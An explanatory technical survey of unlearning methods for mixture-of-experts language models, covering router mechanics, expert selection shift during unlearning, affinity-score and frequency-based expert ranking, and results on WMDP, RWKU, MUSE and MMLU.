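# Unlearning in mixture-of-experts language models by training only the experts that handle the target knowledge

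## Mixture-of-experts layers and what unlearning asks of them

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This knowledge might be private details about a person, the text of a copyrighted book, or material that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Researchers developed most unlearning methods on dense language models, where every parameter helps process every word. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead, in which each word passes through only a small part of the network. If a few identifiable parts handle most of the unwanted material, it may be enough to train only those parts, an approach called localised unlearning.

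In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that training a single expert works best. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, disagree. They hold that the unwanted knowledge is stored in several experts at once. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what an expert is and how a model selects among its experts.

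### How the layer works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state on its own. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. For each token, a small linear map called the router scores the experts and picks the K with the highest scores.

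Write $u_t$ for the hidden state of token $t$ as it leaves the attention step, and $N$ for the number of experts in the layer. The router holds one vector $e_i$ for each expert, and the dot product $u_t \cdot e_i$ is that expert's raw score. A softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$s_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_t \cdot e_j)}$$

The layer keeps the K largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result, $g_{i,t}$, is the gating score of expert $i$ for token $t$. The output of the layer is the incoming hidden state plus the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

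$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t)$$

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets out this generic form, and Zhuang and colleagues use it too. Only K of the N terms are nonzero, so the hardware computes only K experts. A developer can therefore add experts, and with them parameters, while the compute per token stays about the same.

In a layer with four experts and K = 2, suppose the raw scores for some token are 1, 2, −1 and 0. The softmax gives 0.24, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.09. Experts 1 and 2 have the two highest values, so the layer computes $u_t + 0.24\,\mathrm{FFN}_1(u_t) + 0.64\,\mathrm{FFN}_2(u_t)$, and experts 3 and 4 do not run. The two weights used add up to only 0.88 because the softmax ran over all four experts. Zhu and colleagues write the layer with a softmax over the selected experts alone, which would give 0.27 and 0.73 here. The same experts run either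 way, but the gating scores differ, which can matter when they are averaged over many tokens.

Expert 1 is selected over expert 4 because its raw score is higher by 1. Any change to the router or the hidden state that reverses this order removes expert 1 from the computation entirely. Researchers call this "expert selection shift" when it happens during unlearning.

Training is sparse in the same way. As Xie and colleagues point out, an expert's parameters receive a gradient only from the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so text that never reaches an expert can't erase or protect anything in it.

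### Shared experts and finer experts

Dai and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the earlier designs, which often had only 8 or 16 experts per layer. With so few experts, each one receives tokens on very different subjects and has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights. Tokens that go to different experts also tend to need some of the same knowledge, so several experts each learn it.

Their answer to the crowding was to cut each expert into smaller ones and activate proportionally more of them, at the same total cost. With 16 experts and K = 2 there are 120 possible pairs. After splitting each expert into four, there are 64 experts and K = 8, which allows more than 4.4 billion combinations. For the duplicated knowledge they set aside a few shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores are. If the first $K_s$ of the N experts are shared, the layer becomes

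$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + \sum_{i=K_s+1}^{N} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t)$$

and the router chooses only among the remaining experts, the routed ones.

A smaller expert is a narrower target, which should make it easier to remove one subject and keep the others. A shared expert has no gating score, so a method that ranks experts by gating score leaves it out, even though it helps process every token of the unwanted text. Not every model has shared experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 small experts per layer and no shared one, and relies on load balancing during training to let common abilities form among the routed experts.

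### The models tested

Four open-weight models recur in the experiments. Zhuang and colleagues report the parameter counts and four shared experts of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) gives the figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and also describes Mixtral 8x7B. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives Mixtral's total parameter count to one decimal place. Zhu and colleagues describe Qwen3-30B-A3B.

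| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | K | Shared experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion | – | – | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 30 billion | about 3 billion | 128 | 8 | none |

Mixtral differs from the other models in using a larger share of its experts. Each token passes through a quarter of them in every layer, compared with a sixteenth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Of the two models that Zhuang and colleagues studied most closely, Qwen1.5-MoE was built from an existing dense model, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite had experts from the start of training.

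None of the four models is large compared with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts*. Zhuang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models of that size, so any claim about localised unlearning in the largest models is an extrapolation.

### The unlearning problem

An unlearning task starts from a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set carries the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set serves to preserve everything else. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, Zhuang and colleagues write the task as

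$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here the loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set $D_f$, the loss $\ell_r$ falls as the model gets better on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\ell_r$ relative to $\ell_f$. Training starts from the original parameters.

The ideal result would be a model that had never been trained on the forget set. Deleting those texts from the training data and retraining would in principle produce one, but Xie and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for large language models, and Zhu and colleagues remark that unlearning exists to avoid the burden of retraining. Deletion requests under privacy law could also keep arriving, and each would require another full training run.

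Without the retrained model, researchers can't compare an unlearned model directly with the ideal, so they rely on test scores. They also approximate the retain set, which is formally all the training data except the forget set, with a modest sample of other text. For hazardous knowledge, Xie and colleagues use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. How well such generic text protects the experts that matter is an open question.

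### Four ways to write the loss

Most of the experiments use one of four objectives. All four come from work on dense models, and none has a term specific to experts or routers. Three use cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a language model, which is low when the model gives high probability to the actual next token.

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by using the negative cross-entropy on the forget set as its loss, so each step makes the unwanted text less probable. It has no retain term, and its loss has no lower limit, so nothing in the objective stops the damage.

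Gradient difference (GDIFF, or GradDiff or GD in some papers) keeps that unbounded forget term and adds ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set, weighted by $\lambda$. Training now pushes the loss up on the forget set and down on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of answers that the model should come to disfavour, relative to a frozen copy of the original. With $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the probabilities that the current model and the frozen copy assign to a text $y_f$ after a prompt $x_f$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the forget loss in the notation of Zhu and colleagues is

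$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x_f)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_f\mid x_f)}\right)$$

Once the text is far less probable under the current model than under the copy, this loss and its gradient approach zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhuang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so their version probably behaves more like gradient ascent than its name suggests.

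Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states rather than output probabilities. At a chosen layer, it pushes the hidden states of forget-set tokens towards a fixed random vector multiplied by a large constant, so later layers receive noise instead of content. A second loss term keeps the hidden states of retain-set tokens close to those of the original model.

Zhu and colleagues also test a variant of gradient difference called KL. Its retain term penalises divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set, whereas the one in gradient difference penalises only a poor fit to the text.

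### The tests and their ideal values

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 0.25, which is the ideal score after unlearning. A score well below 0.25 would be no better, since a model must know the right answer to consistently avoid it. Zhuang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues report scores on the cybersecurity questions, and Xie and colleagues report scores on both the cybersecurity and biology questions.

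Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions has little room to fall. Before unlearning, Xie and colleagues measured 0.42 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.39 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only 0.17 and 0.14 above chance. On the biology questions, the same models started at 0.65 and 0.59. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between methods on cybersecurity is therefore a sizeable share of the possible drop to chance.

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) covers facts about 200 famous people. Zhuang and colleagues took 100 of them as targets and used their Wikipedia descriptions as the forget set. The model fills in blanks and answers short questions, and ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the correct answer appears in its reply in the right order. The ideal score after unlearning is 0. A model that produces nonsense also scores 0, which is one reason a forget score means little without a measure of what the model retained.

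MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests the unlearning of copyrighted text. The experiments use four of its measures. Two should be low after unlearning, namely how closely the model continues a passage word for word and how well it answers questions about the forgotten text. The third, how well it answers questions about related text it should keep, should be high. The fourth, privacy leakage, measures whether an attacker can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data. It compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the text, so it should be close to zero, and large positive or negative values are bad. Training a reference model is feasible here, and Zhu and colleagues, who use the news articles in MUSE, did so by fine-tuning the same base model on only the retained text.

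The usual MUSE procedure first trains the model on the text in question, so that there is something to unlearn. Zhuang and colleagues avoided the benchmark because extra training of mixture-of-experts models is unstable and can collapse. Xie and colleagues skipped this training for the other half of MUSE, the Harry Potter books, because the released Qwen3-30B-A3B already scored 45.8 out of 100 on questions about the books.

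Utility usually means accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of four-option questions from school and university subjects. Before unlearning, Zhuang and colleagues measured 0.60 for Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.55 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.69 for Mixtral, and Zhu and colleagues measured about 0.70 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Chance is again 0.25, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.43 removes about half of the model's margin above chance. Differences within a paper are safer to interpret than differences between papers, because model versions and prompts vary. Xie and colleagues found 0.57 for the chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and Zhu and colleagues show the model a few worked examples before each question, while Zhuang and colleagues show none.

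### Localised unlearning

Localised unlearning keeps the same objective but trains fewer of the model's parameters. Researchers run a sample of the forget set through the original model and rank the experts by their average gating score, called the affinity score. They then freeze everything except the top-ranked experts, and in some versions their routers, and apply GA, GDIFF, NPO or RMU to those alone. According to Zhuang and colleagues, training one expert and its router changes 0.06% of the parameters in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has roughly 1,700 routed experts across its layers, and 0.41% in Mixtral, whose experts are fewer and much larger. The method assumes that the weights most active on the unwanted text also store it, and that little else of value depends on them. Gating scores measure how heavily the model uses an expert on a given text, which is only indirect evidence of what the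 expert contains.

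## Why training the whole model fails

In a pilot study on WMDP, Zhuang and colleagues took four unlearning methods built for dense models (GA, GDIFF, NPO and RMU) and applied them unchanged to two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For comparison, they ran the same methods on two dense models, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They tuned the settings for each pairing of method and model and kept the best result. Most of the mixture-of-experts results showed weaker forgetting and a much larger loss of MMLU accuracy than the dense results.

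The table gives their figures for the two mixture-of-experts models. The forget score is accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, ideally 0.25.

| Objective | Weights trained | Qwen forget score | Qwen MMLU | DeepSeek forget score | DeepSeek MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.419 | 0.598 | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| GA | experts and routers | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.246 | 0.315 |
| GA | routers only | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.238 | 0.332 |
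| GA | experts only | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.260 | 0.344 |
| GDIFF | all | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.393 |
| NPO | all | 0.345 | 0.461 | 0.320 | 0.470 |
| RMU | experts in three layers | 0.261 | 0.356 | 0.253 | 0.454 |

Gradient ascent (GA) on experts and routers together lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score from 0.598 to 0.339, removing about three-quarters of its margin above chance. To check whether they had trained the wrong weights, Zhuang and colleagues repeated GA on the routers alone, which left MMLU at 0.298, and on the experts alone, which left it at 0.324. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had similar losses.

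The routers-only runs changed no expert weights, so the experts can't have lost any knowledge. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions still fell to about chance. Changing which experts run, and how much each one contributes to the output, was enough to stop the model from answering correctly.

RMU damaged the models even though it trained far fewer weights. Its original settings for mixture-of-experts models did not make either model unlearn the target knowledge, so Zhuang and colleagues instead trained all the experts in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers. NPO appears to do less damage than the other methods, but it also removed less of the target knowledge.

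Other groups found similar losses. Xie and colleagues ran GA, GDIFF and NPO on the chat versions of the same two models. MMLU fell from 0.595 to between 0.230 and 0.322 on Qwen1.5-MoE, and from 0.567 to between 0.247 and 0.372 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Their NPO run on Qwen1.5-MoE removed more of the target knowledge than the run in the table and ended at 0.248 on MMLU, so NPO may look milder in the table because unlearning was incomplete. Zhu and colleagues found that unlearning lowered MMLU on Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 0.70 to between 0.32 and 0.48. The loss depends partly on the test format. When the prompt contained no worked examples, their unconstrained models kept around 66% of the original MMLU score.

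There is good evidence that mixture-of-experts models fare badly on WMDP, but weaker evidence that their architecture is the reason. Zhuang and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with two dense ones, but the models differ in many ways besides their experts, and each experiment was run only once. Zhu and colleagues took their comparison figures for dense models from published results on Zephyr-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

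Whole-model training does not always fail. On RWKU, the test about famous people, NPO cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's forget score from 0.538 to 0.097 and lowered its MMLU score by less than 0.02. But RMU on the same task lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score to 0.242, slightly below chance.

### How tokens move to other experts

To find the cause, Zhuang and colleagues examined the routing, first counting how many tokens of the WMDP forget set DeepSeek-V2-Lite sends to each expert. With 64 routed experts and K = 6, an even spread would give each expert about 9% of the tokens, but around six to nine experts in each layer handled most of them. Their first insight was that text on a narrow topic relies heavily on a few experts, the natural target experts, and only lightly on the rest.

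The second insight is that unlearning can redirect tokens away from the target experts. Suppose the router sends a forget-set token to a target expert, and GA is making the correct next token less probable. Training can change the target expert's weights until its output no longer helps, or it can lower that expert's routing score, or raise another's, until the target expert drops out of the top K. In the second case, the replacement expert's output is less useful, so the correct next token becomes less probable and the forget loss improves, even though the target expert still holds whatever it held before.

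At the next training step, this token no longer changes the target expert. Its gradient instead updates the replacement expert, making the correct next token even less probable. But the replacement also processes other text, and the model's performance on that text suffers. If the router then stops choosing the replacement for this token, a third expert is damaged in the same way. Zhuang and colleagues call the rerouting a shortcut and its result "fake unlearning". Direct tests, covered later, are needed to establish whether the bypassed experts keep the knowledge.

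The paper's third insight, a claim based on this sequence, is that MMLU accuracy collapses mainly because the shift in expert selection exposes non-target experts to unlearning.

Zhu and colleagues add that training might favour the shortcut because very few weights control every expert in a layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each router has 128 × 2,048 weights, about 262,000, and all 48 routers together make up roughly 0.04% of the model. Zhu and colleagues also report that the unlearning loss has larger gradients on the routers than on the experts, though they give no figures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. A larger gradient on the router therefore does not by itself make the router move further.

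### A different choice with the same router

The routing can also shift when no router weight changes, because earlier experts helped to produce the hidden state that the router receives.

Suppose a token enters an expert layer with hidden state (1, 0), and K is 2. The router selects expert A with gating score 0.5 and expert B with gating score 0.25. A outputs (2, 0) and B outputs (0, 4). The layer's output is then

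$$(1,0) + 0.5\,(2,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) = (2,1)$$

Now let unlearning change A's weights so that it outputs (0, 0). The layer's output becomes (1, 1). Leaving out the attention step in between, the next layer's router receives (1, 1) where it used to receive (2, 1). Its own vectors are the same as before:

| Expert in next layer | Router vector | Score for (2, 1) | Score for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
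| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |

Before the change, the router picks experts 1 and 2. Afterwards it picks experts 1 and 3, so any further unlearning on this token will train expert 3 instead of expert 2. The new choice also changes this layer's output, which feeds the routers in later layers, so a small edit in an early layer can alter routing in later ones.

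Text that has nothing to do with cybersecurity may also rely on expert A. If it does, it may reach different experts in later layers because expert A now produces different output.

### Two measurements of the shift

Zhuang and colleagues ran GA on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and tracked how many of the originally selected experts the model still selected on the forget set, averaged over all layers. This overlap fell steadily while the forget loss improved. It also fell when they kept the routers fixed, as expected from the example.

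Zhu and colleagues measured something else under a similar name. For an input $x$, let $S_\ell^{\text{pre}}(x)$ and $S_\ell^{\text{post}}(x)$ be the sets of experts that the router in layer $\ell$ picks before and after unlearning. Routing stability in that layer is the average Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\mathrm{RS}_\ell = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\frac{|S_\ell^{\text{pre}}(x)\cap S_\ell^{\text{post}}(x)|}{|S_\ell^{\text{pre}}(x)\cup S_\ell^{\text{post}}(x)|}$$

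Here $Q$ is a sample of the retain set, and the reported figure is the average over layers. A value of 1 means that none of the expert selections changed. In the example above, the selection changed from {1, 2} to {1, 3}, which gives 1/3, even though half of the selected experts stayed the same.

After unconstrained unlearning on WMDP, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a routing stability of 0.21 with GDIFF, 0.42 with KL, 0.43 with RMU and 0.45 with NPO. The range was similar on the news articles in MUSE, from 0.26 to 0.43. With K = 8, a stability of 0.45 means that the router still selected roughly five of the original eight experts, and 0.21 means fewer than three. Picking eight of the 128 experts at random would give about 0.03, so some of the original routing remained.

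Zhuang and colleagues measured routing on forget data and Zhu and colleagues measured it on retain data, so the two results do not confirm each other. Only the first is direct evidence about the shortcut, in which forget-set tokens leave their target experts. The second concerns whether ordinary text still reaches the experts it used to reach. Routing could change for one kind of text and not the other, but the changes are probably linked, since both kinds share the same router weights and pass through many of the same experts.

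Low routing stability on either kind of data also doesn't prove harm. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained from scratch without the forget set might route text differently from the original. Routing stability measures how closely the unlearned model's routing matches the original's, and nobody has shown that this is the right standard.

### Freezing the routers

Moving the routers is only part of the problem, because freezing them does not solve it. Zhu and colleagues froze the routers while running RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sent all of the unlearning gradient into the experts. The forget score stayed at 0.26 and routing stability on retain data rose from 0.43 to 0.57, but MMLU accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.32.

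Most of the shift can therefore occur even if the routers don't change. Routing stability, which starts at 1, fell by 0.43 when only the hidden states changed and by 0.57 when the routers could change too. Zhu and colleagues often call the problem router manipulation, which understates this drift. The experts-only GA runs of Zhuang and colleagues on two other models support the same practical conclusion, that leaving the routers out of training does not protect MMLU accuracy.

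### What causes the utility loss

Zhuang and colleagues measured the falling overlap, the low routing stability and the drop in MMLU accuracy, but they inferred that damage to non-target experts causes the drop. To support this inference, they cite earlier work that found a model loses utility when researchers try to unlearn something it never knew. They did not test whether the same holds for single experts inside a model.

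The paper's own routers-only runs are hard to reconcile with the claim. MMLU accuracy fell about as far as in the other GA runs, even though no expert was damaged. This drop must have come from sending ordinary text to the wrong experts or from weighting the right ones badly.

Zhu and colleagues ran two further experiments that help to separate damaged experts from misrouted text. In one, they restricted router updates so as to preserve the routing of forget-set text. In the other, they let RMU run without any restriction and then adjusted only the routers, so that retain text got back its original routing scores. The details of both belong with the methods for holding the routing in place, but the results bear on the cause:

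| RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B | Forget score | Routing stability (retain data) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Routers frozen | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Forget-set routing constrained | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Routers corrected after unlearning | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

A constraint meant to keep forget-set tokens on their original experts raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.06, which suggests that their moving to other experts was not causing most of the harm. The test is imperfect, because Zhu and colleagues do not report how well the constraint kept the routing fixed, and drifting hidden states could still have changed it.

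The after-the-fact correction gives stronger evidence because it leaves the experts' weights as they were after unlearning. It still brought MMLU accuracy back to 0.66, close to the original 0.70. With the other three objectives, the same correction recovered between about half and 70% of the lost accuracy. On this model, misrouted text seems to account for most of the lost utility, and damaged experts for a smaller part that varies with the objective. Nobody has published the same experiment on the two models that Zhuang and colleagues studied most closely.

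Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, also blame misrouting, but their evidence is weaker. They fine-tuned dense models with three small add-on experts per layer to play 15 characters, then used gradient difference to remove two of the characters. The weights given to the experts shifted widely for the 13 remaining characters, and performance on those characters dropped. But all three experts run on every token, so there is no top-K selection. Before unlearning, any one of the experts alone also did nearly as well as all three, so sending text to the wrong expert should do little harm. The damage may well have come from changes to the experts themselves.

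*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation, which is that unlearning changes weights that general abilities also depend on. This is plausible, but it applies equally to dense models, so it can't explain on its own why mixture-of-experts models would lose more.

Xie and colleagues argue that the damage occurs in the target experts. Generic retain text seldom reaches those experts, so the forget loss changes them a lot while the retain loss barely protects them. This can't explain why GA fails, since GA has no retain loss. For gradient difference, they replaced WikiText with retain text about biology and cybersecurity, which is routed more like the forget set. Whole-model training then did about as well as their localised method, which kept MMLU accuracy within 0.014 of the original on both models. At least for this objective,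 the choice of retain text explains much of the failure. It is unclear whether the better text protected the target experts' weights, the routing, or both.

Such closely matched text is not always available. Xie and colleagues also kept WikiText and applied gradient difference only to the experts that the forget set activates unusually often, leaving all other weights unchanged. MMLU accuracy ended at 0.573 on Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 0.230 when they trained the whole model, and at 0.534 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 0.372. Forgetting was about as good as with whole-model training on Qwen and better on DeepSeek. Training fewer experts avoids damaging the others and probably also reduces the drift in the hidden states that later routers receive, so either effect could explain the higher accuracy.

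## Scoring experts by their gating scores on the forget set

Training a few experts does less damage than training the whole model, but researchers first have to decide which experts to train. Ranking them by their average gating score on the forget set takes only forward passes through the original model.

### The affinity score

Zhuang and colleagues draw a sample of the forget set and run it through the unmodified model. For every token and every layer, they record each expert's gating score, which is zero if the expert is not among the top K. They average these scores over the tokens of each sequence, then over the sequences, and rank the experts by the result:

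$$a_{i,j} = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t} g_{i,j,t}, \qquad s_i = \frac{a_{i,1} + a_{i,2} + \cdots + a_{i,Z}}{Z}$$

Here $g_{i,j,t}$ is the gating score of expert $i$ for token $t$ of sequence $j$, $T_j$ is the number of tokens in that sequence, and $Z$ is the number of sequences. The average $a_{i,j}$ covers a single sequence, and $s_i$, the average over all $Z$ sequences, is the expert's affinity score.

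Take a layer with three experts and K = 2, and a sample of two sequences, one with two tokens and one with three. Suppose the gating scores are as follows:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1, token 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Sequence 1, token 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Average, sequence 1* | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sequence 2, token 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sequence 2, token 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
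| Sequence 2, token 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| *Average, sequence 2* | 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| **Affinity score** | **0.35** | **0.25** | **0.28** |

Expert A ranks first, so it becomes the target expert. If we averaged over all five tokens instead, the longer sequence would count for more and expert C would rank first with 0.34, ahead of A with 0.28. The two averages are equal when all sequences have the same length.

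The gating scores in a layer add up to at most 1 for each token, so if the router used all 64 routed experts in a DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer equally, each would have an affinity score of at most 0.016. The highest score Zhuang and colleagues report for this model, on RWKU, is 0.211, more than 13 times as high.

If the softmax runs over only the selected experts, every token contributes the same total to the affinity scores. If it runs over all experts before selection, tokens whose routing weight is concentrated on a few experts contribute more. Affinity scores are therefore not directly comparable between models that apply the softmax differently.

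### The score's origin in fine-tuning

Researchers first used this score to teach models new tasks. In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted DeepSeek-V2-Lite with expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), which ranks the routed experts in each layer by their average gating score on the task's data, then trains the top ones and freezes everything else. They tested it on mathematics, code and four narrow tasks: turning spoken-style requests into structured commands, summarising customer service calls, predicting legal judgments, and translating Cherokee into English.

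Wang and colleagues compared the six most-used experts in each layer and found that two samples of the same task shared nearly all six, while samples of different tasks shared almost none. Training the top-ranked experts raised the average task score from 33.6 to 50.2, close to the 51.0 from training the whole model. It also reduced general ability less, from 62.4 to 60.6, compared with 58.8 after full training.

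To check whether the ranking mattered, they replaced the chosen experts with the same number of random ones, and the average task score fell by 4.4 points. This supports the ranking, but the random experts still gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement over the original model. More than half of the loss came from Cherokee translation, where the score fell by 20.4 points. The random experts did slightly better on two of the eight tests.

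Using the same score for unlearning requires the stronger assumption that a high-scoring expert already holds the target knowledge. For learning a task, an expert that processes many of the task's tokens is a good candidate because changing its weights changes the model's output on those tokens.

### Counting tokens

A simpler measure is activation frequency, the share of tokens for which an expert is among the top K. Wang and colleagues compared the gating score with activation frequency divided by K, which makes the values in a layer add up to 1. The two did about equally well, with activation frequency giving a slightly lower task score (49.4 versus 50.2) and slightly better general ability (61.5 versus 60.6).

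Zhuang and colleagues prefer gating scores because the layer weights each expert's output by its gating score. A plain count of activations ignores these weights, so an expert with a weight of 0.15 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.80. In the example above, the activation frequencies are 0.4 for expert A, 1.0 for B and 0.6 for C. The router selects B for every token but always as the second choice, so B has the highest activation frequency and the lowest affinity score.

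Xie and colleagues use activation frequency because it is a factor in the gradient an expert receives during unlearning. They show that an expert's forget gradient equals its activation frequency multiplied by the average gradient over the tokens that reach it. If those averages are similar across experts, an expert that processes twice as many forget-set tokens as another receives about twice the gradient.

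But the average gradient itself depends on the gating scores. The layer multiplies the output of expert $i$ by $g_{i,t}$, so the gradient of the forget loss $\ell_f$ with respect to that expert's weights $\theta_i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_f = \sum_t g_{i,t}\, J_{i,t}^{\top}\,\delta_t$$

where $J_{i,t}$ is the derivative of the expert's output with respect to its weights, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for token $t$. Each token's contribution is proportional to its gating score. Other things being equal, the affinity score should therefore be a better guide than activation frequency to how strongly unlearning will act on an expert.

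### Subtracting use on general text

Both measures can select an expert that is busy on the forget set only because it is busy on all text. Jin and colleagues ran into this while designing a method that adds new experts to a model by copying existing ones. They wanted copies of experts specific to hazardous material, and they warn that frequency on that material alone tends to pick general-purpose experts. Their solution is to subtract the frequency on general text:

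$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}}$$

Here $f_i^{\text{harm}}$ is the activation frequency of expert $i$ on the target text and $f_i^{\text{std}}$ is its frequency on general text, for which they use educational web pages. Suppose three experts have these frequencies:

| Expert | Forget set | General text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
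| F | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Expert D ranks highest by activation frequency, but it also helps process more than half of ordinary tokens. Expert E ranks highest by the difference score. It processes three-quarters as many forget-set tokens as D but only one in twenty ordinary tokens, so changing it should do less harm to the model's general abilities.

A drawback of the subtraction is that it ranks F above D, even though F processes only a tenth of the forget set. If D holds much of the unwanted knowledge along with general knowledge, selecting experts by the difference score will miss it. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using a two-step rule to find language-specific experts. It first takes the experts that the router selects most often for each language, then keeps as exclusive only those used mainly for that language. With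 a shortlist of two, the same rule would first drop F and then reject D, leaving E.

The result also depends on the general text whose scores researchers subtract. If that text contains little computer code, experts that handle ordinary programming will look specific to cybersecurity.

It is unclear how often raw frequency picks the wrong experts. The experts that Xie and colleagues found were used often on the forget set but seldom on WikiText resemble E more than D. Jin and colleagues worked with newer models that have 128 or 256 routed experts per layer, so both observations may be right. In these models, the eight copies they added to each layer initially received 17–27% of the routing weight on biology text, compared with 3–6% under an even split, so the difference score had found experts that were used heavily on the target text.

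Xie and colleagues compared their method with ESFT and with Zhuang and colleagues' method, but the comparison does not show which score is best because the three methods also train different numbers of experts, and Xie and colleagues change the retain loss.

### How much text the ranking needs

Zhuang and colleagues say a sample of over 100,000 tokens is enough to identify the right experts. They tested this on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the WMDP forget set by comparing the top six experts per layer across samples. One subset shared 94% of these experts with the full forget set, another shared 85%, and the two subsets shared 87% with each other. Two random choices of six experts from 64 would share about 9%. The comparison between the subsets is the most informative, because each subset agrees with the full set partly by being contained in it.

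All three figures describe six experts per layer, but the method normally trains a single expert in the whole model. An overlap of 87% means that, on average, less than one of the six experts changes between samples. The changes may mostly affect the fifth- or sixth-ranked experts, whose scores are probably close together, so each layer's top expert could be more stable than the figure suggests.

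The top expert in the whole model might be less stable, because its score must exceed those of the leading experts in every other layer. On RWKU, the two highest affinity scores in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were 0.211 and 0.196, in different layers. A different sample might reverse their order. That would hardly matter here, since MMLU accuracy after unlearning differed by only 0.001 between the two experts.

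Wang and colleagues had chosen a similar amount of text, 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 131,072 tokens in total. For each of their six tasks, two independent samples of that size had most of their top six experts in common.

Many real forget sets would be much smaller. A request to remove information about one person might come with only a page or two of text, and Xie and colleagues warn that small forget sets give noisy routing statistics. If an expert's true activation frequency were 0.3 and tokens were independent, an estimate from $n$ tokens would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / n}$. This is 0.0014 for 100,000 tokens but 0.014 for 1,000, which is too large to reliably separate an expert at 0.30 from one at 0.28. The real error is probably larger, because tokens from the same passage tend to be alike.

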